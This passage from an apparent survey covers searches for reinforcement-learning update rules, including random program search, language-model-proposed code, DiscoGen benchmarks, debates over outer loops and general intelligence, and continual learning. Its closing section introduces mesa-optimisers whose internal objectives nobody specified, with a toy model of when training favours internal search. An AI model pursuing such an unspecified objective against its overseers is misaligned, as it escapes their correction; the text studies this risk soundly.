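4. Add the new program to the population and remove the oldest one.

Training agents takes a lot of compute, so the search first runs each new program on ten random inputs and skips training if the outputs match those of an earlier program. By the end of a search, about 70% of new programs were duplicates. The others were tested on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, and about 40% of them failed. The search covered about 20,000 programs in roughly 72 hours on 300 processors.

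Starting from random programs and training on CartPole and Lunar Lander, the search found exactly DQN's loss, the squared temporal-difference error. With CartPole alone, it found the same loss but with no discount factor. This is less surprising than LPG's apparent rediscovery of bootstrapping, because the search's vocabulary already contained action-value networks, a maximum and the discount factor, and the search only had to assemble them.

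Starting from DQN's loss instead of random programs raised the final training score by 40% and led to two new losses. Let $Y$ be DQN's target and $\delta = Q(s,a) - Y$ the amount by which the estimate exceeds it. The simpler loss, DQNReg, is

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

The extra term penalises high estimates. With a table, the loss is lowest where its derivative $2\delta + 0.1$ is zero, so each estimate settles 0.05 below its target. This has the same effect as subtracting 0.05 from every reward. In the corridor, moving right from cell 4 would be worth 0.95 instead of 1, and moving right from cell 3 would be worth $0.9 \times 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.805$ instead of 0.9. The robot would still go right. The penalty counteracts Q-learning's tendency to overestimate, and it may also help in grid worlds by effectively taking away a little reward at every step. In the experiments, DQNReg's estimates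 stayed well below the true values.

The other loss, DQNClipped, is

$$L = \max\left[Q(s,a),\ \delta^2 + Y\right] + \max\left[\delta,\ \gamma\left(\max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

The first maximum equals $Q(s,a)$ when the estimate is too high by less than 1, and $\delta^2 + Y$ otherwise. For an overestimate of 0.1, this term has a slope of 1 and DQN's loss has a slope of 0.2, so this term pushes the estimate down five times as hard. The second maximum usually has no effect on the gradient. After early training, the loss behaved like DQN's on about 95% of updates.

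DQNReg came from a search on three grid worlds. It matched or beat DQN and double DQN on almost all the other grid worlds and control tasks, and solved some that they could not. Co-Reyes and colleagues also used it to train agents on four Atari games from screen images:

| Game | DQN | Double DQN | PPO | DQNReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 735 | 2,098 | 2,390 |
| Bowling | 50 | 68 | 40 | 81 |
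| Boxing | 88 | 92 | 95 | 100 |
| Road Runner | 39,544 | 44,127 | 35,466 | 65,516 |

This is impressive transfer for a loss that had never been used to train an agent on images. But four games are a small sample, the other methods' scores come from earlier papers, and DQNReg's scores are from the best point in its training.

### Letting a language model propose the code

Random edits work for a graph of 20 operations, but a random change to a complete training procedure usually breaks it. A language model can write code that runs and take earlier results into account. The search runs in a loop in which the model proposes code, the system trains agents with it and scores them, and the best programs go into the next prompt. The language model's weights don't change.

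*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) evolved whole update rules this way. Each candidate was a Python class that could add its own networks and losses, but the policy's architecture and the optimiser were fixed. The prompts banned temporal-difference targets, Q-learning, actor-critic methods and policy gradients to encourage new ideas.

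In 65% of cases, the language model rewrote one major part of an existing rule, guided by that rule's scores and error messages. Otherwise it combined two rules. The search favoured pairs that scored well but had different code, because combining near-copies produces little new.

Each search ran for 10 generations, with 24 new candidates per generation in each of its separate populations. Scoring one candidate took 25 training runs, five on each of five tasks. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics cards, so a search took about 1,200 GPU-hours. Searches with GPT-5.2 reached scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, much higher than the 0.37 to 0.47 reached with Claude 4.5 Opus, though there were only two searches with each model.

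The best rule, CG-FPD, learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan:

1. Sample several short sequences of actions close to what the policy would do.
2. Use the learned model to predict the rewards each sequence would bring and whether the episode would end.
3. Sample again, closer to the best sequences, and repeat a few times.
4. Train the policy towards an average of the sequences' first actions, in which better sequences count for more.

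After training, the agent chooses actions using only the policy, without planning. The runner-up, DF-CWP-CP, also learns a model but improves the policy by differentiating through the predicted steps. It gives less weight to predictions that are likely to be wrong.

The table shows average returns on the five tasks that the search did not use. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a hand-designed method for continuous actions that learns from replayed data and rewards the policy for staying random.

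| Task | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

CG-FPD was far ahead on Swimmer and far behind on Walker2d. Sygkounas and colleagues call the new rules competitive, which is fair for CG-FPD on most of these tasks. But the scores are each agent's best during training, and on most tasks performance fluctuated and often fell by the end. The scores were also measured after a round of tuning, which probably used these tasks even though the search had not.

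### RLDiscover

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts from working versions of SAC, PPO and DQN and uses a language model to rewrite up to five functions: the observation encoder, the value target, the critic's loss, the policy's loss and the exploration bonus. At first, each edit changes only one function. UCB1, one of the bandit algorithms compared with RL², chooses the function by treating each one as an arm and the improvement in score as the reward. Later edits can change several functions together.

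Each search has a budget of 240 candidates. On average, 230 of them train for 50,000 steps, about 18 continue to a test of 200,000 steps, and five reach the final test of a million steps with three agents each. This takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 if every candidate took the full test. However, the short test can eliminate rules that learn slowly at first but do well later, which is the same bias that truncated meta-gradients have.

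The final programs improved on their starting points in every case, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the starting point:

| Starting program | Tasks | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Own version of SAC | 17 | 39.8% |
| Own version of PPO | 5 | 83.6% |
| Own version of DQN | 4 | 32.1% |
| Open-source versions of SAC | 9 | 2.6% |

The open-source programs often started out much stronger. On the half-cheetah robot, for example, one scored 11,002, while the researchers' own SAC scored 5,094. In six of the nine open-source comparisons, the improvement was smaller than the combined spread between training runs. Much of the large gain in the other rows may therefore come from repairing a weak implementation.

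The paper's most striking number, a 363-fold improvement, comes from a task where a robot arm pushes an object. The original program scored 5, while three agents trained with the new program scored 240, 4,459 and 776.

Li and colleagues also tested four of the evolved programs on eight other movement tasks each. Three programs beat the researchers' own SAC on six or seven of the eight. The fourth beat it on only two, probably because it changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of steps. Schedules transferred better when they were based on the fraction of training completed.

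Nearly all the evolved programs replaced the critic's squared error with a loss that limits the influence of large errors. In one of them, an error of $\delta$ costs

$$\ell(\delta) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\delta^2}{2\kappa} & |\delta| < \kappa\\[6pt] |\delta| - \dfrac{\kappa}{2} & |\delta| \ge \kappa\end{cases}$$

This is a scaled version of the Huber loss, a standard tool in statistics. With squared error, an error of 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as an error of 1, but with $\kappa = 2$ the gradient is only twice as large. The program sets $\kappa$ by tracking the 90th percentile of recent errors, so the loss adapts to the scale of the rewards. The program also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, and it increases the difference when SAC's two critics disagree more than usual.

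### Neural rules, distilled rules and proposed code

These searches compared their results with hand-designed algorithms, while in 2025 Goldie and colleagues compared ways of finding a rule with one another. They evolved neural networks for LPO's penalty and for several optimisers, including OPEN, and trained LPG with meta-gradients. They then distilled some of these networks by training a new network, or fitting a formula, to give the same outputs for the same inputs. They also asked a language model, o3-mini, to propose code, starting from a hand-designed algorithm. The table gives overall ratings for these methods.

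| Method | Environment steps needed | Time to find the rule | Time to run it | Readability | Handles many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rule | Many | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distilled into a network of the same size | No more | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distilled into a smaller network | No more | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Distilled into a formula | No more | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
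| Proposed by a language model | Few | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

No method gave the best returns in every case. Among replacements for PPO's penalty, the language model's code did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. Its proposals stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks. For a simple optimiser whose only inputs are the weight, its gradient and averages of past gradients, the language model did best on both training and new tasks.

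OPEN has about 20 inputs, some of them unusual. On a version without memory, the language model failed badly, and many of its proposals caused errors even though the prompt explained each input. For the version with memory, its best proposal was very similar to Adam and beat the neural optimiser on new tasks, but later attempts to use more of the inputs performed much worse. The language model couldn't compete on LPG at all, because there was no suitable hand-designed rule to start from.

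Distilling a learned algorithm into another network of the same size sometimes improved transfer a little, perhaps because the copy leaves out details that fit only the training tasks. Fitting a formula worked for LPO's penalty, but not for the optimisers, which have more inputs.

The language model had an advantage over the neural rules because Goldie and colleagues tuned its code's settings, such as the step size, separately for each test task. They also ran each search only once, and the rankings may have changed since then because newer models are much stronger than o3-mini.

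### Has the proposer just read the literature?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, so they may be recombining known methods instead of discovering new ones. Sygkounas and colleagues describe their rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms. Li and colleagues say the individual ingredients of their programs aren't new, though they consider some of the combinations and schedules novel.

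The ban on known methods is a useful test, but the search still stayed fairly close to the literature. Learned models, planning and training a policy to copy a planner all already existed. CG-FPD also refines its plans with the cross-entropy method and trains its policy to imitate them, although the initial prompt had banned both cross-entropy methods and imitation learning.

Li and colleagues point out that their searches repeatedly found the same improvements without sharing results. For example, 16 of the 17 best SAC programs use a loss that limits large errors. But if the same language model generates the code in every search, it may keep producing the same textbook fix. The scores show that such a loss works, but the agreement between searches is weak evidence that nothing better exists.

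However, resemblance to known work doesn't prove copying. Co-Reyes and colleagues used random edits and still found penalties similar to ones that researchers were developing by hand at the time. Different searches can reach similar answers because they are aimed at the same problem, in this case overestimated values. Recombination can also be useful, since Rainbow combined six published ideas and greatly outperformed each of them.

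The language model did well when it could start from PPO or Adam, but poorly when it had to use OPEN's unusual inputs. So far, language models have mostly found improved versions of existing methods, and there is little evidence that they can find good rules that are very different. A neural rule that starts from random weights, such as DiscoRL's, doesn't need a published algorithm as a starting point.

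### Algorithm discovery across machine learning

AI researchers also design algorithms other than RL update rules. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which generates research tasks in 14 areas, including image classification, language modelling and several kinds of RL. In each task, an agent, which is a language model that can run code, writes part of a training program, such as the loss or the optimiser. The agent can experiment on some datasets, and the system then tests its algorithm on hidden ones. People have already chosen the problem and the measure of success, so the tasks cover only part of a researcher's work.

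An area with $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the code has

$$6b\,(2^m - 1)\left(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1\right)$$

possible tasks. The 6 comes from three measures of success and two starting points, a working program or an empty file. The second factor counts the ways to choose at least one part to rewrite. The third counts the ways to use each dataset for experiments, for testing or not at all, with at least one in each of the first two groups. The total is about 99 billion, but 98% of these tasks come from a single area, RL with several agents, and many differ only slightly.

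Goldie and colleagues selected a fixed set of more than 70 evaluation tasks, called DiscoBench. They tested three open models with three attempts per task, starting from empty files. The table shows how often each agent produced a valid program and its Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess. The standard program uses well-known algorithms for every part.

| Model | Valid, one part to write | Valid, all parts to write | Rating on known datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
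|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard program | | | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 892 | 931 |

All three agents rated below the standard program, although they could have matched it by writing the same well-known algorithms. On the usual Elo scale, DeepSeek-V3.2's rating means that its algorithms would beat the standard ones in about 36% of comparisons on the known datasets and 30% on the hidden ones. The drop suggests that it fitted its algorithms partly to the datasets it could see. Many attempts failed because of simple errors, such as code that assumed a fixed data size. Stronger closed models, which the experiment didn't include, might do considerably better.

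Starting from a working program made the tasks easier. In a smaller test, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of valid programs from 75.4% to 92.4%, but the resulting algorithms often stayed close to the originals.

Researchers can also search for a better research agent. Goldie and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revise DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions 30 times based on how well DeepSeek's algorithms did on hidden datasets. This adds another outer loop, of the kind Schmidhuber had in mind in 1987. The agent's rating on hidden datasets was 965 when all 30 revisions used the same task and 1067 when each used a different one. In areas of machine learning not used in the revisions, the rating rose only from 983 to 1024, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

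## What the progression implies for general intelligence

By 2025 learning had taken over the features, the value estimates, the policy and, in DiscoRL, much of the update rule. Some researchers expect this to continue until an outer loop produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI as capable as a person across the whole range of intellectual work. Their argument has three premises:

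1. As computing power has grown, learned components have tended to replace hand-coded ones.
2. The learning algorithm is one more component, so the same should happen to it.
3. An outer loop that trains a learning algorithm on a broad enough range of tasks will produce a general learner.

If all of this is true, an outer loop is more likely to find general intelligence than people are to design it.

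### The bitter lesson and AI-generating algorithms

The claim about history usually rests on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a program that makes better use of computation eventually overtakes theirs. Many chess researchers tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. In Go, search and self-play succeeded about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-coded features.

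Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. A few years later, far more computing power is available, but the added knowledge often hinders the program from using it.

These examples support the claim that learning replaces hand-coded knowledge. They give much less support to the claim that learning will replace hand-coded learning algorithms, because people wrote the search procedures and learning rules that succeeded. Sutton recommends building in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and the methods he names are search and learning.

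Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, takes the further step. In computer vision, people first tried to program whole systems. Later they hand-coded features and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 they let networks learn everything. Clune expects the machinery of learning to go the same way. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts with very little and learns how to produce general AI. It has three "pillars":

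- learning the network's architecture;
- learning the learning algorithm, as MAML and RL² do in part;
- generating the environments in which agents learn.

In what Clune calls the manual approach, researchers invent each building block of intelligence and then combine them. His partial list has 58 blocks, including value functions, trust regions and replay memories. Fifty-eight blocks form 1,653 pairs, and two blocks that work well separately may not work well together. Rainbow showed this on a small scale, since Double Q-learning greatly improved DQN but made little difference alongside five other extensions. Clune also doubts that small teams publishing a few papers a year could combine all the blocks, which might take a project like the Apollo programme. He expects the manual approach to give better results in the near term but thinks an AI-GA is more likely to reach general AI first,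 though he is very uncertain about this.

His other main argument is that one such process, Darwinian evolution, has already produced the human mind. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes evolution as the outermost of several nested loops. Over many generations, evolution builds in what stays the same everywhere, such as basic physics. Over a lifetime, a person learns the structure of whole families of tasks, such as finding the way around cities, and can then quickly learn a single new task, such as finding a certain restaurant in an unfamiliar city. For example, animals have an innate tendency to form place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location, but they have to learn the map of each new environment.

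Evolution proves that an outer loop can produce general intelligence, but not that this is the easiest way. Clune himself calls the amount of computation evolution needed unfathomable.

### Whether learning has replaced design or moved it

Each time a learned component replaced a hand-designed one, people had to design something else: the replay memory and target network for DQN, the outer-loop algorithm for RL², and the training environments and stabilising penalties for LPG. Clune and Wang both accept that meta-learning moves the design work from the learning algorithm to the process that produces it.

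Some of the design work has disappeared. Choosing a set of Atari games for meta-training specifies much less about how to learn than writing PPO does, and the resulting rule can train agents in 3D worlds that weren't used in meta-training. But people still invent the most important parts. In 2019, Clune noted that automated searches had found the best-performing architectures on the image benchmarks CIFAR and ImageNet, whereas today's language models use the transformer, which people designed. Developers also train these models with gradient descent and hand-designed methods such as GRPO, and no published update rule learned by an outer loop has replaced them. The historical trend of learned components replacing hand-designed ones is therefore strong for knowledge about a task, but so far weak for the algorithm that acquires it.

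Clune proposes that an outer loop should learn the environments too. He considers this pillar the hardest and the least studied. Self-play generates ever stronger opponents, but the game stays the same, so no amount of self-play in Go will teach an agent to write poetry. An algorithm that invents new environments needs a way to measure which ones are useful, and rewarding general intelligence directly wouldn't work. Clune borrows an example of someone trying to breed intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. All the bacteria fail, so the scores don't show which ones to keep. GROOVE and AdA avoid this problem by choosing tasks that suit the agent's current ability, but they choose from a space of tasks that people defined.

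### What a broader range of tasks buys

In the Bayesian account of RL², a network's training distribution serves as its prior, so more varied training gives it a broader one. The cost of this breadth follows from the formula for the network's predictions. If task $m$ has probability $p(m)$ in training, the probability that an ideal network gives to a sequence $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_{m'} p(m')\,P(x|m') \ \ge\ p(m)\,P(x|m)$$

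Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 P(x) \ \le\ -\log_2 P(x|m) + \log_2\frac{1}{p(m)}$$

The left side is the network's total prediction loss in bits. The right side is the loss of a predictor that knew the task from the start, plus a fixed penalty. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, the penalty is about 10 bits over the whole sequence, however long it is. With a million tasks it is about 20 bits, the same as the loss from guessing 20 coin tosses, so covering many more tasks adds little to the prediction loss.

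A broad prior can make exploration very slow. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be behind any of $N$ doors, and an agent can open only one at a time. It needs $(N+1)/2$ attempts on average, which is about 500 for a thousand doors and 500,000 for a million. An agent with a narrower prior can start with the doors it rates most likely. Breadth alone therefore doesn't let an agent learn as quickly as people do. The agent also needs training tasks structured like the world, so that some guesses are much better than others.

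If a task could never have come up in training, $p(m)$ is zero and the inequality sets no limit on the loss. But a prior that covered everything a person might have to learn would amount to general intelligence for practical purposes. The difficulty is finding training tasks that cover, for example, a science that doesn't exist yet.

Real networks can do better than this theory guarantees, because a procedure that solves many training tasks may also solve tasks outside the training set. DiscoRL's success in unseen games and AdA's fast adaptation suggest that training on a wide range of tasks helps. But both results come from games and simulations, so they give little indication of how much it would help elsewhere.

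### The cost of the outer loop

An outer loop has to run the inner loop many times. Let $S$ be the cost of finding a new rule, $c$ the cost of an ordinary training run, and $q$ the fraction of that cost the new rule saves. The search pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{S}{qc}$$

training runs. If the search costs as much as 1,000 runs and the rule halves the cost of each, this takes 2,000 runs. For small agents, which researchers train by the thousand, that could be a good investment. It would be a poor one for a company that trains a few very large models a year, unless a rule found with small agents also works for large ones. An expensive search like DiscoRL's relies on that kind of transfer.

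Time may limit the outer loop more than money does. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, considers an inner loop that has to build an understanding of the world from scratch, as a child does. He expects one run to take weeks or months, and perhaps over a year. If each run takes a month, only 120 can be done in sequence in a decade. If each run shows only whether the latest change helped, the outer loop gets at most 120 bits.

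Byrnes calculates that the best loss found by Co-Reyes and colleagues contains at most 104 bits, enough to pick out one of about $2\times10^{31}$ programs, while LPG's rule has about 270,000 parameters. A search limited to about a hundred bits could tune an algorithm that people had designed, but couldn't invent a complex one from scratch.

Running many agents in parallel would give more information, and gradients give more than one bit per run. LPG and DiscoRL also save time by adjusting the learning rule after only a few of an agent's updates. But this brings back short-horizon bias, which could eliminate a general learner that needs months to overtake a simpler one.

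Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution was slow for reasons that don't apply to AI development. Genes don't record what an animal learned during its life, so most of that knowledge is lost with each generation, while developers can copy a network's weights from one run to the next. Byrnes also considers copying weights, but he points out that a changed algorithm can use the old knowledge only if people design a format that both versions share. Designing that format already determines much of how the system works.

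In a reply to Byrnes, one commenter agreed that progress in meta-learning had been weak and estimated that producing AGI this way would therefore take roughly $10^{33}$ operations instead of $10^{28}$, though both numbers are guesses. The commenter regarded this hundred-thousand-fold increase in computation as a modest delay that didn't rule out the approach.

### Byrnes's case for a hand-written learning algorithm

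Byrnes defines the evolution analogy narrowly. In his version, people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. The outer algorithm does most of the design, so people may not understand why the inner one learns. The AGI is the inner algorithm alone, running without further help from the outer one. He expects at least one of these conditions to fail.

He prefers to compare the human genome with a programmer's code. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution and write the learning algorithm. Automated search might still choose its settings, as it did for the discount factor in the work of Xu and colleagues.

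One of Byrnes's reasons is that engineers have rarely copied evolution's method. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed flying machines over many generations. A commenter replied that machine learning differs from other engineering because it already depends on enormous automated searches, and Byrnes largely accepted the point.

Byrnes also argues that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as an image classifier, which runs thousands of times a second and has to contain a lot of detail about what trucks look like. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and, in his view, follow a few simple principles. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses, which would hold more than 12,500 gigabytes at one bit each. Byrnes concedes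 that counting synapses overstates how much a brain stores, but he still concludes that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. If so, the innate learning algorithm is compact, and people might be able to work it out. But its compactness would also make it easier for an automated search to find, so it doesn't clearly favour either approach.

Learned algorithms may also be inefficient. If a network needs to sort a list and its designers didn't foresee this, training may produce a sorting procedure made of matrix multiplications, which would be far slower than ordinary code. Byrnes therefore expects a learned AGI to run more slowly than a hand-written one, possibly by orders of magnitude. A commenter estimated the slowdown at well under a factor of ten, because designers can choose an architecture that suits their hardware and let training find a good use for it. Neither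 measured it. The proofs about attention layers partly support the commenter, since they show that a single layer can carry out a TD or Sarsa update with its existing operations. They don't cover tree search, which Byrnes gives as a harder case.

Part of Byrnes's case is now out of date. In 2021 he wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that any exceptions hadn't led to state-of-the-art results as far as he knew. DiscoRL has since matched or beaten strong hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. When a commenter objected that Co-Reyes and colleagues' search had invented TD learning, Byrnes answered that the researchers had deliberately included it among the possible programs. This answer works less well for LPG and DiscoRL, where nobody specified what the predictions should mean. But people still designed part of DiscoRL's agents, so the outer loop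 produced at most part of the design.

The most important reply is that an automated search had already produced a learning algorithm by 2020. GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, although nobody had programmed that ability. Byrnes answered that this isn't the right kind of learning for an AGI, because GPT-3 could not keep adding to its knowledge indefinitely unless its weights were trained further.

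He sees two obstacles to a network that does both. The first is that the more a system knows when it starts, the less its training rewards it for learning something new. The second is that developers would have to solve the same problem twice, once with an algorithm that stores knowledge in weights and again with one that stores it in activations. He thinks they would rather keep the weight-changing algorithm running after release. LaMer is a small exception to the first obstacle, because its training rewarded a model for using what it had learned from failed attempts.

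### The Era of Experience and language models

In April 2025 David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that training on human data will reach a limit because the data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They expect further progress from agents that learn mostly from their own experience, in one continuous stream that may last for years. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

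The essay is mainly about what agents should learn from. Its argument doesn't depend on having an outer loop design the learning algorithm, so people who disagree about Clune's proposal can still agree with the essay.

Both authors have since founded companies. Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Its stated mission is to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh, first author on the LPG and DiscoRL papers, will run its reinforcement learning work. The company therefore has the expertise to search for update rules, though its mission would also allow people to write them by hand.

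Sutton founded Oak Lab, whose name matches OaK ("options and knowledge"), an architecture he presented in 2025. In OaK, people specify how the agent forms features, turns them into subtasks, learns skills for those subtasks and plans with the skills. All the parts keep learning, and an outer process tunes a separate step size for each weight. This is closer to what Byrnes expects than to an AI-GA, because people write the learning algorithm and meta-learning adjusts its settings. So far both companies have stated aims. Ineffable's funding isn't evidence that its approach will work.

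Other researchers think language models already have most of what they need. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way people keep learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem may be easier than it seems. The post *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will be quite useful substitutes in 2026 and 2027. It also describes a failure in which one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple.

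The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regard the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle. A model's weights stay fixed after release, and training them further on new material tends to overwrite what they already store, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data, work out what problem it is facing, and absorb the results without losing earlier knowledge.

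Part of the dispute is about what to call learning. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning counts as learning mathematically, but that only experiments can establish how far it goes. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the difference between context and weights is smaller than it looks. In the simplest case, let $a$ be the output of an attention layer for some token without the context, $a'$ its output with the context, and $W$ the weights of the next layer. Then

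$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\,a,\qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

The context therefore has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by $\Delta W$. However, $\Delta W$ depends on $a$, so it differs from token to token, and it disappears when the context does. The formula doesn't show that a context can do everything that months of lasting weight changes can.

### The linear algebra experiment

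Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, illustrates the disagreement with a thought experiment. A language model trains on text without any linear algebra or anything that builds on it. It then receives linear algebra textbooks in its context and has to answer difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

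Byrnes's reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers, and each concept has to build on what earlier layers have computed, so a textbook full of new concepts would require more layers than the model has. Writing notes wouldn't help, according to Byrnes, because on the next pass the notes are just more text about concepts the model doesn't understand. A student can read her notes easily after a few weeks because studying changes the weights in her brain.

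The main reply in the discussion is that written tokens carry results from the last layer back to the first. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layer computations in sequence, compared with 100 in a single pass. It could also learn to write explanations using concepts it has already learned, which a textbook author can't do for it. But each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only 17 bits at most, while the activations it replaces consist of thousands of numbers.

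The model also stores activations from earlier tokens, so it doesn't process its context entirely from scratch. But a layer can use only what lower layers computed for those tokens. If understanding a matrix took 60 layers, the result is available only from layer 61 upwards.

Byrnes's argument shows that a frozen transformer is badly suited to this kind of learning, but not that useful notes are impossible, and nobody has done the experiment. The results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against him, because a frozen model worked out the rules of games it had not seen and used its notes to play well. But a small game has far fewer interlocking concepts than linear algebra. His opponent in the discussion added that automating AI research may not require so much new understanding, since models have already learned most of the relevant mathematics.

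Some researchers are trying to combine the two kinds of learning. In Doc-to-LoRA, a method from February 2026, one network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of extra weights for a language model. That network acts as a neural update rule for the language model, although Byrnes doesn't accept the method as real continual learning. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tests whether a model that recognises its current task from context can then change only the relevant weights. An earlier method from Clune and colleagues, ANML, used an outer loop to learn which parts of a network should change, and it handled 600 tasks in sequence. If such methods work at scale, an outer loop would have helped to solve the problem that Byrnes expects people to solve by hand.

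### Results that would favour each side

The linear algebra experiment would be strong evidence if it included a second model whose weights are trained on the same textbooks. If the frozen model could solve new problems, Byrnes would be wrong about where understanding has to be stored. If only the second model could, he would probably be right. If both failed, the test might have been too hard.

Byrnes suggests a test that needs fewer resources, for transformers that imitate a teacher's learning history. Researchers would stop the teacher's training well before it reaches its best performance, train the transformer only on that shortened history, and then run the transformer for longer in the same environment. If the transformer has learned how to learn, it should keep improving past the best performance in that history, whereas if it has memorised the teacher's discoveries, it should stop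 at about the teacher's level.

In the discussion, a commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample, but later agreed that the relevant graph didn't show the transformer surpassing its teacher. The commenter's other example, OmniRL, learned new tasks after training on randomly generated MDPs, but didn't beat PPO agents trained for those tasks. Algorithm Distillation didn't surpass its source algorithms' final scores either.

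Researchers could test the practical claim by giving two copies of a model the same unfamiliar job for several months, letting one only keep notes and the other also update its weights. If the copy that only kept notes performed as well as the other, continual weight updates would matter less than Sutton and Byrnes think. If it stopped improving early while the other continued to improve, longer contexts would look like a temporary substitute for updating the weights.

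The claim that an outer loop will find general intelligence needs separate evidence. It would be much stronger if developers replaced their hand-written training methods for the largest models with a rule discovered on small agents. It would be weaker if Ineffable Intelligence or Oak Lab built a general agent around a learning algorithm that people wrote, even though that would confirm much of what Silver and Sutton predicted. If a language model wrote the next learning algorithm as code, the result would be harder to classify, because people could read the algorithm, as Byrnes expects, but an automated process would have designed it, as Clune expects.

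## What a learned algorithm aims at, and whether it can be read

A reader can tell what a hand-coded rule optimises from the rule itself. In Q-learning, for example, the update equation includes the target. An RL² network contains no such equation. The outer loop selected its weights because they earned reward on the training tasks, and any procedure that earned that reward would have sufficed.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, therefore distinguish what a system was optimised for from the objective, if any, that the system itself optimises for. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.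 A trained network may likewise do no searching. If it does run a search of its own, they call it a "mesa-optimiser" and its objective, which no programmer specified, a "mesa-objective".

### When training favours an internal search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so training has no reason to produce a search there. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off in varied environments, and illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose an environment has $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Optimisation is measured in bits, and each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training supplies $P$ bits. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$ of them, and training has to divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

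$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The search term isn't divided by $N$, because the network can use its whole search in whatever situation it meets. With the invented values $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best choices are:

| Situations | Best amount of search | Total bits per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

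Pressure towards short programs also favours search, since a procedure that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. Memory helps search by giving the network more time to compute, while a penalty on running time discourages search. Gradient descent may also fail to find a search procedure if partly formed versions don't improve performance.

### "Go to the corner"
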